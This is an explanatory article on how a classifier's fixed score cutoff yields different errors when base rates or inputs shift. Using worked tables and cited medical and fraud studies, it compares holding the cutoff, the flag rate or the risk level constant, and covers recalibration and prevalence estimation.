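# Fixed Score Cutoffs Under Changing Base Rates, and Who Decides to Recalibrate

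## How a fixed cutoff's errors depend on the base rate

Hospitals, banks and public agencies use classifiers to pick out the few cases that need attention. A classifier is a model that takes data about a case, such as a patient's laboratory values or the details of a card payment, and returns a numerical score. The score is higher the more likely the case is to be a true one, meaning that the patient has the disease or the payment is fraud. The institution flags every case whose score reaches a set cutoff, often called a threshold or an operating point, and acts on it, for example by alerting a nurse or holding the payment.

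Whoever sets a cutoff uses past data, in which true cases had a certain frequency, to balance catching more true cases against raising fewer false alarms. If true cases later become rarer or more common, or if the model starts to receive different data, the same cutoff produces a different number and mix of errors, even though nobody has changed the system. Somebody has to notice this, and somebody needs the authority to move the cutoff or adjust the score. That could be the vendor, which builds and supplies the model, or the deploying institution, which is the hospital, bank or agency that acts on the flags. What either of them can see and sensibly do depends on some simple arithmetic.

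### Errors, precision and calibration

A classifier with a cutoff can flag a non-case (a false flag, or false positive) or leave a true case unflagged (a miss, or false negative). Sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-cases it flags. Medical papers usually report the complement of the false-positive rate, called specificity, so a specificity of 95% means a false-positive rate of 5%. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate are each calculated within one group, so neither depends on how large the two groups are.

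The people who answer the flags mostly care about precision, the share of flagged cases that are true cases. Medical papers call this positive predictive value. Precision depends on the base rate, or prevalence, which is the share of all scored cases that are true. Readers can easily mistake sensitivity for precision. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. About 86% of patients with the cancer test positive, but this does not mean that a patient who tests positive almost certainly has cancer, though many readers will conclude that it does.

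If π is the prevalence, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

The numerator is the share of all cases that are both true and flagged. The denominator is the flag rate, which is the share of all cases that are flagged, correctly or not. The flag rate determines the workload.

Many models also turn the raw score into a probability. Calibration is how well those probabilities match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten patients with a predicted risk of 10% will turn out to have the condition. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe a doctor who suggests a biopsy whenever the risk of high-grade prostate cancer is at least 10%. If the model overestimates risk, a doctor who follows this rule will order many unnecessary biopsies.

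### One cutoff, 100,000 cases

Suppose a model scores 100,000 cases, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% at its cutoff. In the table, both rates stay fixed and only the prevalence varies.

| Prevalence | True cases | True flags | Misses | False flags | Flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 500 | 400 | 100 | 4,975 | 5.4% | about 7% |
| 2% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 | 4,900 | 6.5% | about 25% |
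| 8% | 8,000 | 6,400 | 1,600 | 4,600 | 11.0% | about 58% |

The number of false flags barely changes, because non-cases make up nearly the whole population in every row, while true flags and misses rise and fall in proportion to the prevalence. At 2% the staff deal with about three false flags for every true one. At 0.5% they deal with about twelve, and might reasonably conclude that the software is broken. At 8% most flags are right, but the system misses four times as many true cases as at 2%, so the harm from misses increases even though precision improves.

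The number of flags is a poor guide to changes in precision. When prevalence falls from 2% to 0.5%, the number of flags drops by only about a sixth, while precision drops by more than two thirds.

The same pattern appears in *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), which considers a classifier with a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 96%. When half of all cases are true, 94 of every 100 flags are correct, but when only 5% are true, fewer than 48 are. Precision measured on a balanced test set can therefore look excellent but be almost useless for predicting performance in a population where true cases are rare.

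Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect on real data. Their detector looks for sudden jumps in the price of a stock-index future to find when US authorities released economic news, and official calendars show which detections were real. On the Federal Reserve's meeting dates, all of which had an announcement, none of the detections were false. On the first Fridays of each month, 82% of which had a jobs report, 9.0% of detections were false. On business days 6 to 16 of each month, about 10% of which had an inflation release, 81.7% of detections were false. Using the average precision from the Federal Reserve dates and the Fridays to predict precision on the inflation dates would have given 95.5%, but the actual figure was 18.3%. The formula above predicts 17.7% when given the correct prevalence and sensitivity.

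The detector's false-positive rate was about 36%, which is very high. The test on the Federal Reserve dates could not have revealed this, because all of those dates were true cases and none could be a false positive.

### Prevalence shift, input shift and changed risk

The table rests on the assumption that the base rate changes while the two rates stay the same. This is true of a pure prevalence shift, in which true cases become more or less common but the distribution of scores within each group, cases and non-cases, doesn't change, so the cutoff still divides each group at the same point. An example is a bank that suddenly faces four times as many frauds of exactly the same kind as before.

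In an input shift, the data fed to the model change. This can change the distribution of scores within each group, and with it the sensitivity and false-positive rate. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) separates changes in the patients (their ages, habits or genetics) from changes in how a hospital acquires the images (scanner, resolution, protocol). A new scanner that makes every image slightly brighter might push thousands of healthy patients over the cutoff even though no more people are ill. In card payments, *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) gives the example of customers whose buying habits change with the seasons while fraudsters' methods stay the same. The technical literature calls input shift "covariate shift", which strictly means that the risk for any given set of inputs stays the same.

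That risk can change too. A patient with the same age, heart function and planned operation may be safer than ten years ago because surgery has improved. This is usually called concept shift or concept drift. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes a model trained to predict COVID-19 deaths using patients treated before vaccination. After mass vaccination, it would badly overestimate the risk of death. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest type of dataset shift for any model, because the training data contain no information about how the relationship between inputs and outcomes will change.

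Van Calster and colleagues report how EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. A change in prevalence alone could not have caused this. If the score distributions among patients who died and patients who survived had stayed the same, fewer deaths would have lowered the average prediction. Surgeons were operating on older patients, which raised the predictions, but those patients survived more often than the model predicted. Both the inputs and the risk associated with them had changed, so a real case can involve more than one kind of shift.

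When prevalence changes, the mix of people being tested usually changes too. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) point out that most diseases run along a continuum, and that tests mostly misclassify people near the diagnostic borderline. Moving a test to a population with less disease usually changes how many people are near that borderline, and typically lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. They imagine a family doctor considering a test for bacterial infection in a practice where 10% of patients with the relevant symptoms have one. A study that compared infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from its orthopaedic clinic found sensitivity and specificity of 97%, which would imply that 78% of positive results in the practice are correct. A study in the general population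 found sensitivity of 72% and specificity of 92%, which would imply only 50%. A doctor who used the hospital figures would therefore greatly overestimate the reliability of a positive result, even after accounting for the practice's prevalence.

The number of flags is also not enough to tell which shift has taken place. In the earlier example of 100,000 cases, suppose flags jump from 6,500 to 11,000, much as sepsis alerts surged in some US hospitals early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Prevalence may have risen to 8%, in which case 6,400 of the flags are true and more staff are needed. Or prevalence may have stayed at 2% while some change in the inputs raised the false-positive rate to 9.6%. In that case only 1,600 flags are true, precision has fallen to about 15%, and the system needs repair.

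### Why the change is silent

Nothing in the software shows when its errors change, because the version number, cutoff and screens stay the same. The measures that institutions quote most often may also barely change. In the worked example, accuracy (the share of all cases that the system classifies correctly) rises slightly, from 94.7% at a prevalence of 2% to 94.9% at 0.5%, while precision falls sharply.

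The other popular measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. It measures only ranking, and Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) note in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* that a pure prevalence shift does not change it. The AUROC is therefore useful for comparing models but nearly useless for detecting such a shift.

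*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in the US Veterans Health Administration, which scores more than five million veterans for their risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. The paper analyses a rule that treats the top tenth of scores as high risk, which fixes the flag rate but lets the raw cutoff vary. Between 2016 and 2020, prevalence fell from 3.8% to 3.0% and precision from 18.3% to 14.3%, while the AUROC remained stable. Accuracy, calculated from the published counts, was 89.87% in both years. Some inputs also shifted as telehealth replaced office visits, but the formula with the 2016 error rates and the 2020 prevalence gives a precision of about 14.9%, so the change in base rate accounts for most of the fall in precision.

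Calibration tends to worsen before ranking does. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical models in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, keeping the models and cutoffs unchanged. For a model that predicts transfer to intensive care, the AUROC went from 0.82 before deployment to 0.81 in the first six months. Over the same period, the calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88, and it later fell to 0.71. The slope is 1 when predicted risks are spread as widely as the real ones, and lower when they are too extreme. Prevalence stayed around 9%. The decline was most closely associated with missing input values, which suggests an input shift, but the study can't show causation.

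Computing precision or calibration requires the true outcomes, which arrive late. In Kopanitsa's four systems, the delay ranged from a day for intensive-care transfers to eight weeks for some confirmed diagnoses. Other outcomes are never observed. If a flag leads to effective treatment, the patient does not deteriorate, and the correct flag looks like a false one in the records. As Van Calster and colleagues remark, nobody observes what would have happened without the intervention. Misses are even harder to find, because institutions rarely investigate unflagged cases. In the worked example, an auditor would have to check about 234 unflagged cases to find one miss at 2% prevalence, and nearly 950 at 0.5%.

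### Retuning, recalibration and retraining

Retuning means moving the cutoff without changing the model. It takes little work and is easy to undo, but its benefit is limited. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026) states, for a system that looks for underwater waves in satellite radar images, that a new cutoff redistributes errors without making the model better at telling cases apart. Suppose prevalence in the worked example has fallen to 0.5%, and a higher cutoff would bring sensitivity down to 60% and the false-positive rate to 1%. The system then raises 300 true flags and 995 false ones, and precision recovers to 23%. It also misses 200 of the 500 true cases, where the old cutoff missed 100. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, which statistics can't determine.

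Recalibration changes how raw scores become probabilities. After a pure prevalence shift from 2% to 0.5%, a case with a stated risk of 20% has an actual risk of about 6%, and a known formula makes the correction. The common methods keep all cases in the same order, so their effect on the flags depends on the kind of cutoff. If the institution acts on a raw score, recalibration changes the displayed probabilities but not who is flagged. With a rule such as "biopsy at 10% risk", it changes who gets a biopsy, which has the same effect as retuning the cutoff. For a rule based on rank, like the one for the veterans, Kolla and colleagues observe that recalibrating the raw scores may not be an appropriate way to adjust who counts as high risk. Developers seem to give recalibration little thought. Godau and colleagues looked at 53 papers that used the same medical image collections as their own study,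 and only one explicitly mentioned it.

Retraining updates the model's parameters with new data. Unlike retuning or recalibration, it can change the order of cases, so it can repair a model that has lost its ability to rank them. It also takes the most work. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (Ong, Struyven and colleagues, 2026) lists three tasks, which are identifying what has shifted, collecting and labeling fresh cases, and checking that the updated model has not lost abilities the old one had. A hospital or bank that bought a closed product cannot retrain it without the vendor.

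The choice of correction depends on the kind of shift, but different kinds are hard to tell apart from outside. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues warn in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) that the light corrections for prevalence assume nothing else has changed. If the shift actually comes from a new scanner, such a correction can make the model's probabilities much worse.

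## Theory: holding the cutoff, the flag rate or the risk level constant

Even if an institution knows that only the base rate has changed, and not a scanner, form or treatment, it still has to choose what to hold constant. It can keep the same cutoff, move the cutoff to keep flagging the same share of cases, or move it so that a case exactly at the cutoff carries the same risk as before. While the base rate is stable, all three rules give the same cutoff, and an institution may never have said which one it follows. When the base rate changes, the second and third rules move the cutoff in opposite directions.

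### The correction for a new base rate

To hold the risk constant, an institution has to work out what a score means at the new prevalence. Bayes' theorem gives the answer. For a case with data x,

odds that the case is true = [P(x | true case) / P(x | non-case)] × [π / (1 − π)],

where π is the prevalence. The first factor, the likelihood ratio, is how much more often data like x occur among true cases than among non-cases. In a pure prevalence shift each group keeps its own distribution, so this factor stays the same and only the second one changes. Dividing the equation for the new prevalence by the equation for the old one removes the likelihood ratio, and taking logarithms gives

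new log-odds = old log-odds + log-odds of new prevalence − log-odds of old prevalence.

The correction adds the same number to the log-odds of every case, so the cases keep their order. If prevalence rises from 2% to 8%, that number is 1.45, which multiplies the odds by 4.26. A stated risk of 1% becomes 4.1%, 20% becomes 52%, and 90% becomes 97%.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved an equivalent formula as a theorem and remarked that it lets people use a classifier on a population it did not learn from. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derived the same correction in a different way that also works for more than two classes. They multiply the probability of each class by the ratio of its new prevalence to its old one, then rescale the results to sum to one. They already called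 the formula well known, and their own contribution was a way to estimate the new prevalence from unlabelled cases.

Both papers assume that the data within each group have not changed. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) states this as a causal claim that the condition produces the data and that populations differ only in how common the condition is. This is plausible for a diagnosis, where an infection causes the fever and the abnormal blood count. It is less plausible for predictions of future events, where the data often describe causes of the outcome. Suppose a model predicts deaths from age, and deaths rise from 2% to 8% of patients because a hospital starts admitting older people, while the risk at each age stays the same. The model's probabilities are still right. Applying the correction would count the change twice and turn a correct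 risk of 20% into an incorrect 52%.

The probabilities must also have been right at the old prevalence. Elkan stresses that the theorem concerns true probabilities, however a model estimates them, and notes that naive Bayes, a common type of classifier, tends to rank cases well but gives probabilities that are too extreme. Adding a constant to the log-odds can't correct that. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* (Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, 2021) traces the most common method of recalibration to a 1958 proposal by Cox. This method multiplies the log-odds by a slope and then adds an intercept. The base-rate correction changes only the intercept, so it would not have helped with the intensive-care model whose calibration slope fell to 0.71.

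Finally, the correction requires knowing the new prevalence. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) uses a pilot set of cases with known outcomes to choose the constant that makes the average corrected probability equal the share of true cases in the pilot, then keeps that constant fixed. If the assumptions hold, this gives the same constant as the formula, apart from sampling error. But outcomes such as a patient's status after two years arrive far too late for the correction to work in real time.

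An institution could calculate sensitivity and the false-positive rate from its records before and after the change, but the results may not show whether the true rates have stayed the same. Medical reviews that pool many studies of a test have often found that its measured accuracy varies with prevalence. Lu, Platt and Dendukuri (2025), in *Examining the Association between Estimated Prevalence and Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, simulated 10,000 studies of 500 people each to find out how this can happen when the test itself is the same everywhere. Measured sensitivity had almost no correlation with prevalence (−0.03) when the reference test that decides who is a true case was perfect, but the correlation was about 0.86 when the reference test made errors.

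In the worked example, suppose the records wrongly label 5% of non-cases as cases, and the model's errors are unrelated to these mistakes. At 2% prevalence, 4,900 of the 6,900 records labelled as cases are really non-cases, and the model rightly leaves most of them unflagged. Its measured sensitivity is therefore 27%, although its true sensitivity is 80%. At 8% prevalence, its measured sensitivity is 53%. An auditor would conclude that the model had greatly improved, when only the base rate had changed.

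Lu and colleagues found one situation in which a correlation appears even with a perfect reference test, which is when a third factor, such as a patient's age, affects both how common the condition is and how well the test works. Sensitivity across the whole population then really changes, and the simple correction is wrong unless applied separately within each age group.

### Three rules, 100,000 cases

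To compare the three rules, take the population of 100,000 cases again. Assume that the scores of non-cases and true cases follow two normal curves of equal spread, with means 2.49 standard deviations apart. A cutoff 1.64 standard deviations above the average non-case then flags 5% of non-cases and 80% of true cases, as before. At the cutoff, the curve for true cases is 2.7 times as high as the curve for non-cases. With a prevalence of 2%, a case right at the cutoff therefore has a risk of about 5.2%. This is much lower than the precision of 25% because precision averages over all flagged cases, and many true cases score far above the cutoff.

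The risk at the cutoff implies a judgement about harm. If a case has probability p of being true, leaving it alone has an expected harm of p times the harm of a miss, and flagging it has an expected harm of 1 − p times the harm of a false flag. Flagging is better when the odds p/(1 − p) are at least the harm of a false flag divided by the harm of a miss. This rule, a simplified form of one in Elkan's paper, does not include prevalence. A risk of 5.2% corresponds to odds of about 1 to 18, so an institution that chose this cutoff deliberately must have thought a miss about 18 times as bad as a false flag.

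Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011) formally define rules like these in *Threshold Choice Methods*. They call a constant cutoff "score-fixed" and a constant flag rate "rate-fixed". Under a "score-driven" rule, the user derives the cutoff from the costs of errors and applies it to the model's stated probabilities. They prove that this rule is the best possible choice for a perfectly calibrated model. If the costs don't change, it holds the risk level constant.

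The table shows what happens under each rule when prevalence moves away from 2%. The constant-risk rows assume that the institution knows the new prevalence and applies the correction.

| Prevalence | Held constant | Flag rate | Sensitivity | Precision | Misses | False flags | Risk at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | all three | 6.5% | 80% | 25% | 400 | 4,900 | 5.2% |
| 8% | cutoff | 11.0% | 80% | 58% | 1,600 | 4,600 | 19% |
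| 8% | flag rate | 6.5% | 63% | 78% | about 2,950 | about 1,450 | 45% |
| 8% | risk level | 20.6% | 92% | 36% | about 620 | about 13,250 | 5.2% |
| 0.5% | cutoff | 5.4% | 80% | 7% | 100 | 4,975 | 1.3% |
| 0.5% | flag rate | 6.5% | 83% | 6% | about 90 | about 6,090 | 1.0% |
| 0.5% | risk level | 1.7% | 61% | 18% | about 195 | about 1,350 | 5.2% |

When prevalence rises to 8%, an institution has to raise its cutoff from 1.64 to 2.15 standard deviations to keep the flag rate constant, or lower it to 1.06 to keep the risk level constant. When prevalence falls to 0.5%, it has to lower the cutoff to 1.55 to keep the flag rate constant, or raise it to 2.21 to keep the risk level constant.

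Holding the flag rate constant and holding the risk level constant move the cutoff in opposite directions after any pure prevalence shift, whether or not the scores follow normal curves, as long as higher scores mean higher risk and the costs of errors stay the same. If true cases become more common and the cutoff stays put, the flag rate rises because the model flags true cases more often than non-cases. Only a higher cutoff can bring the flag rate back down. But the risk at every score has also risen, so a lower score now carries a 5.2% risk, and holding the risk level constant requires lowering the cutoff to that score.

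If a false flag counts as one unit of harm and a miss as 18, total harm at 8% prevalence is about 24,000 units with a constant risk level, 33,000 with a constant cutoff and 54,000 with a constant flag rate. At 0.5% prevalence, the totals are about 4,900, 6,800 and 7,600, in the same order. Whether prevalence rises to 8% or falls to 0.5%, leaving the cutoff unchanged does less harm than keeping the flag rate constant.

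The size of these differences depends on the model. Two curves 2.49 standard deviations apart give a very good AUROC of 0.96. The intensive-care model had an AUROC of 0.82 before deployment. At that AUROC, the constant-risk rule would have to lower the cutoff by 1.1 standard deviations instead of 0.58 after the rise to 8%.

### Arguments for leaving the cutoff alone

The constant-risk rule needs the most information, though it looks clearly best on these numbers. A fixed cutoff needs no new information, and an auditor can check it by comparing the number in the software with the one in the approval document. After a pure prevalence shift, the sensitivity and false-positive rate from the original validation still apply. Staff can also use the flag rate as a warning, since a rise from 6.5% to 11% shows that something has changed, even if it doesn't identify the cause.

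*Individual fairness* is the principle that similar people should get similar treatment. *Individual Fairness in Hindsight* (2018) extends it to decisions that an institution makes one after another. The paper's stricter version applies the principle no matter when people arrive, so two loan applicants with the same score, one in March and one in September, must get the same answer, as they would under a fixed cutoff. The looser version compares each person only with those who came before, and allows treatment to become more generous over time but not harsher.

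When fraud becomes more common, a bank that keeps its risk level constant has to lower its cutoff for holding suspicious payments. It then holds payments that it would have let through a month earlier, which breaks the looser version of the rule. A bank that keeps its flag rate constant raises the cutoff instead, which satisfies the rule but lets more fraud through.

Whether either version favours a fixed cutoff depends on what makes two people similar. If similar means having the same score, the cutoff should stay. If it means having the same risk, a case at the cutoff with a 5.2% risk in March is not similar to one with the same score and a 19% risk in September, so treating them differently is fair. Comparing people by risk seems better where the flag leads to help, since a patient who needs treatment gains nothing from having the same score as someone who was safer. Where the flag is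 a burden, as with a held payment, customers can reasonably object to being treated differently because of what other people have done.

Decision theory also has a fixed cutoff for institutions that don't know what the base rate will be. *Design of Data-Driven Mathematical Laws for Optimal Statistical Classification Systems* (2016) describes the minimax rule, which sets the cutoff so that the expected harm per true case equals the expected harm per non-case. The total expected harm is then the same at every base rate, so the institution doesn't have to estimate the base rate. In the worked example, the minimax cutoff lies only 0.41 standard deviations above the average non-case and flags 34% of all non-cases. It is the best cutoff for a base rate of about 30%, so it makes little sense for an institution whose base rate has never exceeded 8%.

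A fixed score cutoff goes wrong when the base rate changes because the same score then corresponds to a different risk. In an example by Stucchio, a disease outbreak raises the share of infected people from 1% to 10%, while doctors go on treating everyone with a score of at least 0.65. A person with a score of exactly 0.65 now has a nearly 40% chance of being infected. By the correction formula, that chance was less than 6% before the outbreak. Doctors therefore leave many people untreated whose risk is well above the level at which they used to treat. In the worked example, holding the risk level constant would have caught about 980 of the 1,600 cases missed at 8% prevalence.

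The same problem arises between places. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, a paper on tuberculosis, recommends that testing policies consider the threshold for a positive result separately for each setting.

Even when the software's cutoff is fixed, the people who review cases shift their own standards as the base rate changes. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that miss rates in laboratory search tasks have risen from 10% to 30–40% or more when experimenters made targets rare and changed nothing else. Most of the increase occurs because people demand more evidence before saying that a target is present, not because they become worse at telling targets from other items.

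Feedback affects how people respond when the base rate changes. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked people to pick out blast cells, a possible sign of leukaemia, among images of white blood cells. Partway through, the share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20%. Observers who learned after each answer whether they were right became more reluctant to call a cell a blast, while those without feedback changed little or not at all. Medical professionals showed the same pattern as novices, but their shift was smaller. The paper also describes earlier experiments in which people without feedback sorted dots into blue and not blue, and started to call more of the ambiguous dots blue as real blue ones became rare.

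People tend to move their cutoff toward the constant-risk rule when they get feedback, and sometimes toward the constant-flag-rate rule when they don't. Prevalence in most screening is far below 20%, so the effect may differ in size there. Still, if a hospital fixes the software's cutoff and has nurses review the flags, its overall standard may change.

### Constant flag rates

A constant flag rate makes most sense when staff can handle only a fixed number of cases. Suppose a team has time for 6,500 flags and takes them in the order they arrive. At 8% prevalence, a constant risk level would send it about 20,600 flags, of which 36% are true. The team would get through fewer than a third of them and find only 29% of all true cases. It would find 47% with a constant cutoff and 63% with a constant flag rate, which flags only the 6,500 highest scores. This advantage disappears if the team works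 through the flags from the highest score down, since it then reaches the same 6,500 people under every rule.

The usual measure of a model's value is its net benefit, which is the good done by true flags minus the harm done by false ones. This measure normally assumes that someone acts on every flag. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, propose a way to calculate the net benefit that an institution can achieve with limited resources. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, a study of alerts meant to improve palliative care, chooses its risk threshold based on the desired share of patients with an alert, using that share as a measure of the resources the alerts would require.

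A hospital that chooses a cutoff once in this way and then leaves it alone has a fixed cutoff, so the number of alerts will change with the patients. To hold the flag rate constant, the hospital or its software has to keep recalculating the cutoff.

That recalculation is useful when the scores drift. Suppose new equipment raises every score by half a standard deviation and the prevalence stays at 2%. With a fixed cutoff, the flag rate rises from 6.5% to 14.2% and precision falls to 13%. A constant-risk rule that still uses the old conversion from scores to probabilities does equally badly. Holding the flag rate constant moves the cutoff up by half a standard deviation and flags the same people as before. Breast screening in London has used a recall-rate target, which works on this principle.

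Rules based on a flag rate use only the order of the scores, so they also work when the probabilities are poor. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare two models, one of which ranks cases better (AUROC 0.79 against 0.67) but is badly calibrated. Over a range of error costs, the better-ranking model has an average loss of 0.33 when they set the cutoff from its stated probabilities and 0.19 when they choose the flag rate instead. The other model has a loss above 0.19 under every rule they tried. Because their flag rate varies with error costs, the example supports using rank order but not keeping the rate fixed.

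The main weakness of a constant flag rate is that it hides a real outbreak. At 8% prevalence, staff still see 6,500 flags, and 78% of them are now correct, up from 25%. To them, the system seems to be working better than ever. But misses, which nobody sees, have risen from 400 to about 2,950.

The one thing that does change is the cutoff, so an institution that uses this rule should at least record it. But the record doesn't show why the cutoff rose. In the worked example, the fourfold rise in prevalence raises the cutoff by half a standard deviation, almost exactly as much as the drift in scores did. The higher cutoff is correct after the drift, but during the outbreak the cutoff should have gone down. Somebody has to look at outcomes to tell the two cases apart, because precision stays at 25% after the drift and rises to 78% in the outbreak.

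When true cases become rarer, a constant flag rate wastes effort. At 0.5% prevalence, it produces about 4,840 more flags than a constant risk level but finds only about 108 more true cases. That is around 44 extra false flags for each extra true case, although the institution considered a miss only 18 times as bad as a false flag. The top-tenth rule for US veterans has the same problem, since it kept selecting a tenth of them as hospitalisations and deaths became less common.

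### Constant risk levels

A constant risk level keeps the balance of harms that the institution chose. Mishra and colleagues give the example of the 2013 US guideline that recommended cholesterol-lowering statins for people with a ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease above 7.5%. The odds at 7.5% are about 1 to 12, so the guideline implies that the benefit of treating someone who would otherwise fall ill is about 12 times the harm of treating someone who would have stayed well. A doctor in a region with more heart disease has no reason to change that ratio. More patients there will have a risk above 7.5%, so more should be offered statins.

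This works only if a predicted risk of 7.5% matches the true risk. Mishra and colleagues prove that a model has the highest net benefit recalibration can give it if and only if it is calibrated at the threshold. They also report evidence that the risk calculator published with the guideline substantially overestimates risk. Doctors who follow the guideline therefore give statins to some people whose true risk is below 7.5%.

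For a single threshold at a single prevalence, calibration elsewhere hardly matters, since Flores and colleagues show that errors in the other probabilities do no harm as long as they leave each case on the correct side of the threshold. If the prevalence can vary, the model has to be accurate over a wider range. In the worked example, a 5.2% risk corresponds to an original prediction of 1.3% when prevalence is 8%, and of 18% when prevalence is 0.5%. An institution that wants to hold the risk constant through such changes needs a model that is accurate from about 1.3% to 18%, and validation at the original cutoff alone can't establish that.

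Adjusting the cutoff to match prevalence can also cause errors that a fixed cutoff avoids, because the estimate of prevalence may be wrong. Suppose prevalence is still 2%, but an institution lowers its cutoff because it wrongly believes there is an outbreak. It will flag 16% of all cases instead of 6.5%, false flags will rise from 4,900 to about 14,100, and only 12% of flags will be correct.

The balance of harms may differ from case to case. In Elkan's credit card example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment, loses $20 in annoyed customers by refusing a legitimate one, earns 2% of the amount by approving a legitimate one, and loses the whole amount by approving a fraudulent one. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the risk of fraud is at least 40%, a $100 payment at 15% and a $1,000 payment at 4%. A single risk level for all payments would be wrong for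 most of them, whatever the prevalence of fraud.

Harms can also change with prevalence. The calculation for 8% assumed that the 13,250th false flag does no more harm than the first. That is reasonable if a flag triggers an automatic text message. But if it sends a nurse to a bedside, that nurse is unavailable to other patients, and as the ward fills up, each false flag takes care away from somebody who needs it more. The right risk level then rises, and the best cutoff moves back towards the one that a constant flag rate would give.

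How far the cutoff should move depends on whether the institution can find more staff. If it can't, and it handles only 6,500 flags at 8% prevalence, the lowest-scoring case it flags has a 45% chance of being a true case. The institution is then acting as if a miss were only about 1.2 times as bad as a false flag, down from 18 times. That may be the best it can do with the staff it has. But software that keeps the flag rate at 6.5% will make this change automatically, and the people responsible for the patients may never learn that they could have asked for more staff instead.

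## Experiments on detecting shift and correcting for it

Correcting for a new base rate requires that only the prevalence has changed and that its new value is known. Researchers can meet both conditions by drawing samples with different prevalences from one collection of old cases. An institution with a live system has to estimate the new prevalence, often before any outcomes are known, and can't be sure that nothing else has changed.

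### Thirty medical image tasks

Godau and colleagues trained neural networks on 30 public collections of medical images, including X-rays, retinal photographs and endoscopy images. For each task, they set aside 30% of the images to represent the hospital where the network would later be used. They tested the network on a development set with equal numbers of each class, and then on samples of the set-aside images in which the most common class was up to ten times as common as the rarest. In a two-class task, a ten-to-one ratio means that 91% of the images belong to one class. The researchers sampled only by class, which produces a pure prevalence shift.

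Calibration generally got worse as the samples moved further from an even split. Temperature scaling, the most popular way to recalibrate a neural network, did not fix this. It divides all of the network's raw outputs by one number, which makes the probabilities more or less extreme but can't add the constant that a new base rate requires. Godau and colleagues added such a constant for each class and weighted the calibration images so that the classes counted in their new proportions. Calibration error then stayed close to zero up to a class ratio of ten to one.

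In the 24 two-class tasks, cutoffs tuned on the balanced data were no longer the best once the prevalence changed. After recalibration, choosing the more probable class was the best rule if all errors count equally, and it reduced the share of misclassified images by an average of 25% compared with no recalibration. Some of this gain may be unrelated to prevalence, since neural networks tend to be badly calibrated from the start. These tasks were also milder than most screening, because the rarer class never fell below 9% and a miss counted no more than a false flag.

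Accuracy on the development set did not reliably predict accuracy on the deployment samples. The two differed by up to 0.18 without recalibration and by up to 0.41 with it. The larger gap does not mean that recalibration did harm, because recalibration can widen the gap by raising accuracy in deployment. For example, a network with no skill gets half of a balanced test set right. After recalibration for a 91% majority, it will put every image in the common class and be right 91% of the time, a gap of 0.41. The F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was off by up to 0.46 without recalibration and 0.35 with it. Estimates of expected cost stayed reliable when Godau and colleagues calculated them with the deployment prevalence. A hospital therefore shouldn't expect to match a vendor's accuracy figure, but it can combine the vendor's error rates with its own prevalence if those rates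 carry over.

In these experiments, the correction used either the true deployment prevalence or a slightly altered version that imitated estimation errors, and small errors did little damage. An extended version of the work, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025), reports that the prevalence can also be estimated accurately from the data.

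### Estimating the base rate without outcomes

Saerens and colleagues estimate the new prevalence from the model's probabilities for the new cases, in a loop:

1. Take the old prevalence as a first guess.
2. Correct every case's probability for the guessed prevalence.
3. Average the corrected probabilities, and make that average the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

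If the guess is right, the corrected probabilities are right, and their average equals the share of true cases. If the guess is too low, there are more high scores than expected under that guess, so the average exceeds the guess and raises it.

In a simplified version of the worked example of 100,000 cases, the model gives only two probabilities. At the old prevalence of 2%, it correctly gives flagged cases a risk of 24.6% and unflagged cases 0.43%. The prevalence then rises to 8%, which raises the flag rate from 6.5% to 11%. The average of the model's uncorrected probabilities is now 3.1%. Correcting the probabilities for a prevalence of 3.1% raises the average to 4.3%. Repeating the correction with each new average gives 5.4%, 6.3% and 7.0%, until the estimate settles at 8%.

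This only works if the model's probabilities were right to begin with. Suppose the prevalence is still 2%, but the model estimates the risk of flagged cases as 40%, which is too high. The loop then settles at 5.3%, and the institution would wrongly believe that true cases had become more than twice as common.

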